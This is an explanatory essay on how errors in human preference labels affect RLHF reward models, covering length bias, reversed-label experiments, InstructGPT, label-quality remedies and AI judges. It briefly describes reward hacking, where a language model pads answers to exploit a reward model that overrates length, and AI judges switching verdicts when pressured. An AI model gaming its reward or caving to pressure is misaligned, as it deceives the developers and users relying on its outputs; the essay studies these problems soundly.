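A preference that most labellers share can be a taste or an error. Suppose two answers correctly explain how to treat a minor burn, and most labellers choose the longer one because it also explains when to see a doctor. A developer may want the model to learn that taste. If the longer answer recommends putting butter on the burn and most labellers still choose it, they share an error. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, so preferences may never be entirely independent of length.

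Researchers try to tell taste from error by changing one feature of an answer while keeping its quality the same. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to make answers wordier, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, or to turn them into lists. They also had the model rewrite the version without the added feature, so that people compared two rewritten texts. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

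On average, people slightly avoided the exaggerated versions (a correlation of −0.12), and they chose the flattering answer only about half the time. Lists were probably an exception, since reward models strongly favoured them and the majority of people agreed with the models in about 85 per cent of cases.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 comparisons from a public training set. When only one answer was structured, for example as a list, annotators chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. The experiment suggests that this reflects a real preference for lists. When only one answer used jargon, annotators chose it 54.4 per cent of the time. That small advantage may have come from better content, since answers in ordinary data differ in more than vocabulary.

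Mathematics allows a stricter test, because a solution's correctness doesn't depend on its length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) paired concise correct solutions with incorrect ones to test whether reward models would choose a wrong answer for its length. Researchers could give the same pairs to human labellers. A labeller might reasonably prefer a longer correct solution to a shorter one, but choosing a long wrong solution over a short correct one would be an error.

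This approach is harder to apply when a feature is part of what makes an answer good. A researcher who adds 600 words to a legal analysis can't be sure that only its length has changed. Tone is also hard to isolate, as Hosking and colleagues noticed when their cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that some attempts to remove the influence of length from reward models made them worse at predicting labellers' choices. This suggests that length carries some information about what people want.

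A poem or a message of comfort has no answer key, but researchers could ask labellers to choose again after giving them more time and any relevant facts. A labeller who switches after learning that a claim is false had made an error, but one who still prefers the longer answer after reading both carefully probably just likes it better.

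## What label errors do to a reward model, and what reduces them

A reward model can rank answers correctly even if many of its labels are wrong, as long as the errors are random. Errors that most labellers share do more damage because the model learns them as if they were real preferences, and more labels strengthen the effect.

### Random errors

Suppose attentive labellers would choose answer A over answer B with probability p, but a share e of all labels come out the wrong way round, perhaps because people click the wrong button. The share of labels that favour A is then

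(1 − 2e)p + e.

With p at 0.9 and e at 0.1, this comes to 0.82. In the Bradley–Terry model, the reward difference is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so it shrinks from 2.20 to 1.52. A still has the higher reward. The order would reverse only if more than half the labels were wrong.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats careless labellers as tossing a coin. Half of their labels are right by luck, so getting a fifth of all labels from careless people has the same effect as reversing a tenth of all labels.

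The table extends the example to higher error rates. The last column shows the factor by which errors increase the number of labels a developer needs to tell apart two answers of nearly equal quality. For an error rate e, this factor is 1/(1 − 2e)².

| Labels reversed | Labels favouring A | Reward difference | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8 |
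| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 25 |
| 45% | 54% | 0.16 | 100 |

A smaller reward difference matters less than a reversed one. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward model puts all answers in the right order, ideal training on its scores will improve the language model, even if the sizes of the rewards are wrong. Ideal training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If A and B are the only possible answers, both are equally likely at the start, and β is 1, the trained model will give A 90 per cent of the time with the correct rewards and 82 per cent with the shrunken ones. Halving β raises the second figure to 95 per cent, so a developer can make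 up for uniformly smaller rewards by reducing the penalty.

### Shared errors

Now suppose A is better than B by 0.5 in reward, but B is longer, and labellers give it an extra 0.8 for its length. B then leads by 0.3, so labellers choose it 57 per cent of the time. With 100 labels, the standard error is about five percentage points, so A could still get more votes by chance. With 10,000 labels, it is half a point, and B is almost certain to get more.

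Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it predicts labels they have set aside, but this would not reveal the mistake. On pairs like this one, a reward model that favours the longer answer matches 57 per cent of the labels, while one that favours the better answer matches only 43 per cent. A reward model that has learned to favour longer answers can also give new, padded answers higher scores on any subject.

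Nishimori and colleagues argue that their proof also covers one-sided errors. It works for labellers who favour the left-hand answer, because swapping the answers at random turns this habit into random error. It is less convincing for their example of a labeller who favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's regardless of quality, because GPT-4 may have a recognisable style that swapping sides does not remove.

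### Experiments with reversed labels

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed between 10 and 50 per cent of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has 160,800 training pairs. Wu trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the altered data, then tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

For the small model, the average reward difference between chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16 per cent of labels were wrong, and for the larger model it halved at about 33 per cent. Accuracy fell much less. Reversing 10 per cent of labels lowered the small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and with 30 per cent reversed its accuracy was still above 61 per cent.

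Wu treats the halved difference as a serious loss that ordinary accuracy tests miss, but random errors shrink reward differences even when they don't change which response scores higher. With 16 per cent of labels reversed, the formula predicts that a difference of 2.20 will fall to about 1.2. Changes in the small model's rankings are a better sign of harm. Its rankings changed on 11 per cent of test pairs with 10 per cent of labels reversed, and on 20 per cent with 30 per cent reversed. Even these figures overstate the harm, because two models trained on the same clean labels from different random starting points would also disagree on some pairs.

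It also matters which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed the 30 per cent of labels with the smallest reward differences, the small model's preferences changed on 40 per cent of test pairs, compared with 23 per cent when the reversed labels had the largest differences. Labellers make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so tests that spread errors evenly across a dataset may understate their effect. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, and real labellers would get some of them right.

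Other experiments show a gradual decline. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones, some of which were right by chance. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a public test for reward models, fell from 84.3 to 75.7 per cent when half the labels were random, and to 53.2 per cent when all of them were. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 labels, of which 33.6 per cent were wrong, and found the same scaling trend as with clean labels, though with a slightly looser fit. The paper suggests that noisy labels need more comparisons before the errors average out, which agrees with the table above.

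*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) measured the trained language model instead. At error rates below 30 per cent, a ten-point increase in errors lowered the model's win rate by less than ten points. Above 40 per cent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The model still won more than half of its comparisons when 45 per cent of labels were wrong, but fewer than half when the labels were completely random.

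Estimates of how many real labels are wrong vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. In *RLTHF* (2025), a model's judgements conflicted with 25 per cent of the labels in the same dataset. Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers agreed 63 per cent of the time, which also implies an error rate of about 25 per cent if both groups were equally accurate and their errors were independent. A developer would need four times as many labels to make up for an error rate of 25 per cent and about 21 times as many for 39 per cent. Some of the labels counted as errors probably reflect differences in taste.

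### How training exploits a reward model's mistakes

An answer can get a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training makes both kinds of answer more common. Suppose that quality and the reward model's error are independent, and that each has a standard deviation of 1. If a developer generates ten answers and keeps the one with the highest score, its score will be about 2.2 above average, but its quality will be only about 1.1 above average. With 100 answers, the figures are about 3.5 and 1.8. In both cases, quality improves by half as much as the score.

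The outcome is worse if the language model learns an easy way to raise its score. If every 300 extra words add 0.8 to the reward, the model can keep gaining reward by writing more, long after the extra words stop helping the reader. Researchers call this reward hacking. The penalty for moving away from the starting point limits reward hacking but does not correct the reward model's mistake.

Wu tested selection directly by generating 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Reward models trained on varying numbers of reversed labels picked the answers they scored highest, and the model trained on the original labels then scored those picks. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the picks improved on a random answer, and with half of them reversed there was no improvement. Yet every reward model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a rising score is poor evidence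 that answers are getting better. The experiment measures only the harm from the added errors, because the model that scored the picks was trained on labels from Anthropic's crowdworkers and would share any bias in them.

### What InstructGPT achieved

Developers can make a strong practical reply to these worries by pointing out that training on imperfect labels works. The contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT agreed with each other only about 73 per cent of the time, but Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

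Some of the improvement came from first training the model on answers that labellers had written, and reinforcement learning on the comparisons improved it further. Labellers who had supplied none of the training data favoured InstructGPT about as often as those who had. Reward models trained on the choices of four-fifths of the labellers predicted those labellers' choices 72.4 per cent of the time and the remaining fifth's 69.6 per cent of the time.

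A bias shared among labellers would also affect new ones, so these results cannot rule it out. The results on accuracy are harder to attribute to such a bias. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made something up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people and models to repeat common misconceptions.

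GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all, so many of the comparisons probably involved large differences in quality, which labellers judge well. A developer improving an already good model has to rely more on close comparisons, where random errors are more common and a preference for longer answers is more likely to decide the result. So InstructGPT is good evidence that labels of modest quality can turn a poor assistant into a useful one, but weaker evidence that they can keep improving a good one.

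### Reducing random errors

The simplest remedy is to collect several labels per pair. In OpenAI's summary project, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers by five percentage points. However, three labels cost three times as much as one, and a majority vote doesn't correct errors that labellers share. If labellers are right 84 per cent of the time and err independently, a single label is worth about 0.46 of a perfect one by the measure in the table, and a majority of three is worth about 0.74. Three single labels on different pairs are worth 1.39, almost twice as much for the same money, so developers often prefer more pairs to more labels per pair. They still need several labels on some pairs to measure disagreement.

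Giving labellers the same items twice shows how consistent each one is. On pairs with a clear winner, someone who makes random errors 10 per cent of the time will repeat 82 per cent of their choices (0.9² + 0.1²), so a developer can estimate the error rate without knowing the right answers. This method misses systematic errors, because a labeller who always picks the longer answer will look perfectly consistent. It also reduces errors only if the developer acts on the result.

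Developers can use such estimates to weight labellers differently. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which each labeller has a probability q of reporting the choice that the rewards predict. This is the formula for random errors with e = 1 − q, but e now varies between labellers. For a close pair, a label from someone with a q of 0.95 is worth about 20 times as much as one from someone with a q of 0.6. However, a labeller who checks facts while everyone else favours longer answers may get a low q and lose influence.

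The chance of an error can also depend on the pair of answers being compared. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates this chance from features of the answers, such as their length. Its method predicted preferences better than the alternatives at every error rate tested. Standard methods that train the language model directly on pairs deteriorated fastest as the error rate rose. But the errors in the test followed a known pattern, so the method may do less well when the pattern is unknown.

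Attention checks and quizzes can screen out labellers who are careless or have misunderstood the task. The evidence that screening helps beyond that is mixed. InstructGPT's screened contractors did not agree with each other more often than the unscreened group did, and Stiennon and colleagues report that leaving out workers with low agreement rates did not help. Those workers may have supplied useful labels despite their errors, or disagreed for good reasons.

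Wu's experiment with 50 people on Prolific suggests that asking labellers to explain their choices is a weak safeguard. Each person compared 20 pairs of answers. After four of these choices, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, described it as the one they had selected, and asked for their reasons. They failed to point out the switch 91 per cent of the time. One person had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be linked with Lucifer, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet.

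Participants could no longer see both answers, and some may have noticed the switch without mentioning it. Some explanations fitted the answer the participant had originally chosen. The experiment shows that people can write a plausible reason for a choice they did not make, but it does not show that their original choices were random.

### Reducing shared errors

Developers have to know about a shared error before they can correct it. If they know that length adds 0.8 to the reward of the longer answer, they can subtract 0.8, and the better answer in the earlier example is again ahead by 0.5. But some of the 0.8 may reflect useful detail. If 0.6 of it does, the longer answer is better by 0.1, and subtracting the full 0.8 reverses a correct preference. Some attempts to remove the influence of length have made reward models worse at predicting people's choices. Correcting for length also doesn't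 remove the influence of confidence or flattery.

Written rubrics can direct attention to details labellers would otherwise miss, as the detailed rules did for photographs of building entrances. But a mistake in the rubric will lead all the labellers who follow it to make the same error. For example, if a rubric gives credit for citing sources but doesn't require labellers to open them, even careful labellers will reward invented references.

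Experts can recognise errors that crowdworkers cannot, but it is harder to say how much better their labels are. *Whose Gold?* compared the two groups on MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of responses. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups' verdicts differed on 23.6 per cent of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2 per cent, and on the rest of the pairs where they differed, one group called a tie. These 2,885 pairs were probably easier than most, so opposite verdicts may be more common in the full dataset.

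The two groups nevertheless ranked the six models in the dataset in the same order, because most of their differences cancelled out in the averages. This agreement is less reassuring for a reward model, which learns from individual comparisons. If the experts were always right and the crowdworkers' mistakes were random, a developer could make up for a 9 per cent error rate with about 50 per cent more labels. More labels would not help if the crowdworkers consistently preferred a certain style. *Whose Gold?* had no independent answer key, so it cannot show which group was right. Experts can also be biased, like the lawyers who favoured longer analyses.

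Showing labellers an AI's criticisms of an answer could make errors easier to find. The closest evidence comes from the fact-checking experiments, in which an assistant's search results and quotations helped people slightly, but its verdicts misled them when they were wrong. Critiques that point to evidence are therefore safer than critiques that just say which answer is better, but labellers may still overlook errors the AI missed.

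AI can also help find wrong labels after people have supplied them. *RLTHF* reversed the labels that conflicted with its model's predictions (25 per cent in HH-RLHF and 20 per cent in a set of summaries) and trained language models on both versions of each dataset. The revised labels produced the larger improvement in both cases, so the model seems to have corrected more errors than it introduced. But a model that has learned the majority's preferences may also mark a careful minority's labels as wrong.

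### Who supplies feedback now

Projects from 2025 and 2026 use several sources of feedback, often together. Some developers still recruit crowdworkers through platforms such as Prolific.

Other developers use small, closely supervised teams. For *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese-language reward models, 29 professional annotators with university degrees compared answers three at a time. Each completed about 40 comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes, and could use any tools to check facts. Two people labelled each prompt independently and discussed their differences, and further reviewers checked the results. This is far more careful than typical crowd work, but the annotators settled disputes by following the guidelines instead of their own judgement, so the labels reflect those guidelines more than the range of annotators' preferences.

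*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combined human annotators with AI. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the researchers, labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 pairs in total, at 10 to 70 cents each. These labels guided the curation of a much larger collection. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial set produced almost no improvement, whereas adding curated pairs steadily improved the reward model. If the uncurated pairs had contained only random errors, adding so many should have helped. Shared errors could explain why it didn't, but so could repetitive or irrelevant prompts.

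These projects show which methods are in use, but not how much of the industry's feedback comes from each method. Developers who publish their methods may also differ from those who do not.

For mathematics and programming, developers can often do without labellers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the final answer with a stored solution, or runs the code against tests, and gives a reward if the result is correct. A confident tone or an extra paragraph doesn't affect the reward, so the method avoids many of the errors that labellers share.

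The stored solutions still have to be right. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of error. Training with 20 to 30 per cent of the data wrong measurably reduced performance, and training with all of it wrong reduced accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, by 11.4 per cent. With half the data wrong, improved training algorithms still did 3.1 to 7.3 per cent worse than the standard algorithm did with clean data. A wrong solution acts like a shared error because the checker rewards the same mistake every time that question is used. Many requests, such as one for advice about a friendship, have no solution to store.

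### AI judges and simulated people

AI judges can label any kind of answer, and they do not get tired or rush to earn more per hour. A developer can show them every pair of answers in both orders and discard the verdicts that change. Doing the same with people would double the cost of their labels. AI judges with fact-checking tools have also judged long factual answers more accurately than people.

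But an AI judge can inherit human errors and add its own. *Whose Gold?* had three open-weight models judge samples of 2,500 MultiPref pairs in both orders. Where the order did not affect their verdict, the models agreed with the crowdworkers' majority 47 to 54 per cent of the time and with the experts' majority 43 to 47 per cent. Agreement was low partly because the five-point scale allowed ties. The models may have agreed more often with the crowdworkers because they had been trained on crowdworkers' labels, but *Whose Gold?* could not test this because the models' training data were unknown.

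Changing the order of the answers reversed the verdict on 24 to 45 per cent of pairs, depending on the AI judge. When the required output format changed but the instructions stayed the same, one judge gave the same verdict on only 47 per cent of pairs. Of the reversals, 146 went from the first answer to the second and three went the other way. If a developer uses a single AI judge, its odd habits affect every label, whereas one person's habits in a group of human labellers affect only some.

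Pressure can also change a judge's verdict. Wu told AI models that the answer they had rejected was much better and asked them to reconsider. Across 13 models, the median rate of switching to that answer was 91 per cent. A developer collecting labels would have no reason to argue with the judge, and newer models may be less easily swayed, but the result is a reason not to hint at the expected verdict in the instructions.

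Replacing people is harder still when the aim is to find out what they think. A digital twin is an AI model that answers questions as a particular person would, based on information about them. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites promising early results from a project that built twins of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. The twins predicted further answers with 72 per cent accuracy, which was 88 per cent of the accuracy achieved by using people's own earlier answers to predict their later ones. The paper also warns that such evidence comes from a narrow set of experiments and surveys, some of which may have been in the models' training data.

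More recent tests have been less favourable. The Pew Research Center tested whether AI could reproduce the results of high-quality polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Center's surveys of digital twins estimated American public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) describes a study in which digital twins also failed to reproduce the views of the individuals they represented.

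Pew's test differs from most preference labelling because a survey's only standard of correctness is what people think. A twin that misreports a Republican voter's opinion of a politician is wrong, however reasonable its answer. An AI judge checking facts can be right when most labellers are wrong, for example if it notices a dangerous drug dose that they would have missed. Pew's result is therefore evidence against using AI to learn which answers different groups of people like, but only weak evidence about whether AI can find factual errors.
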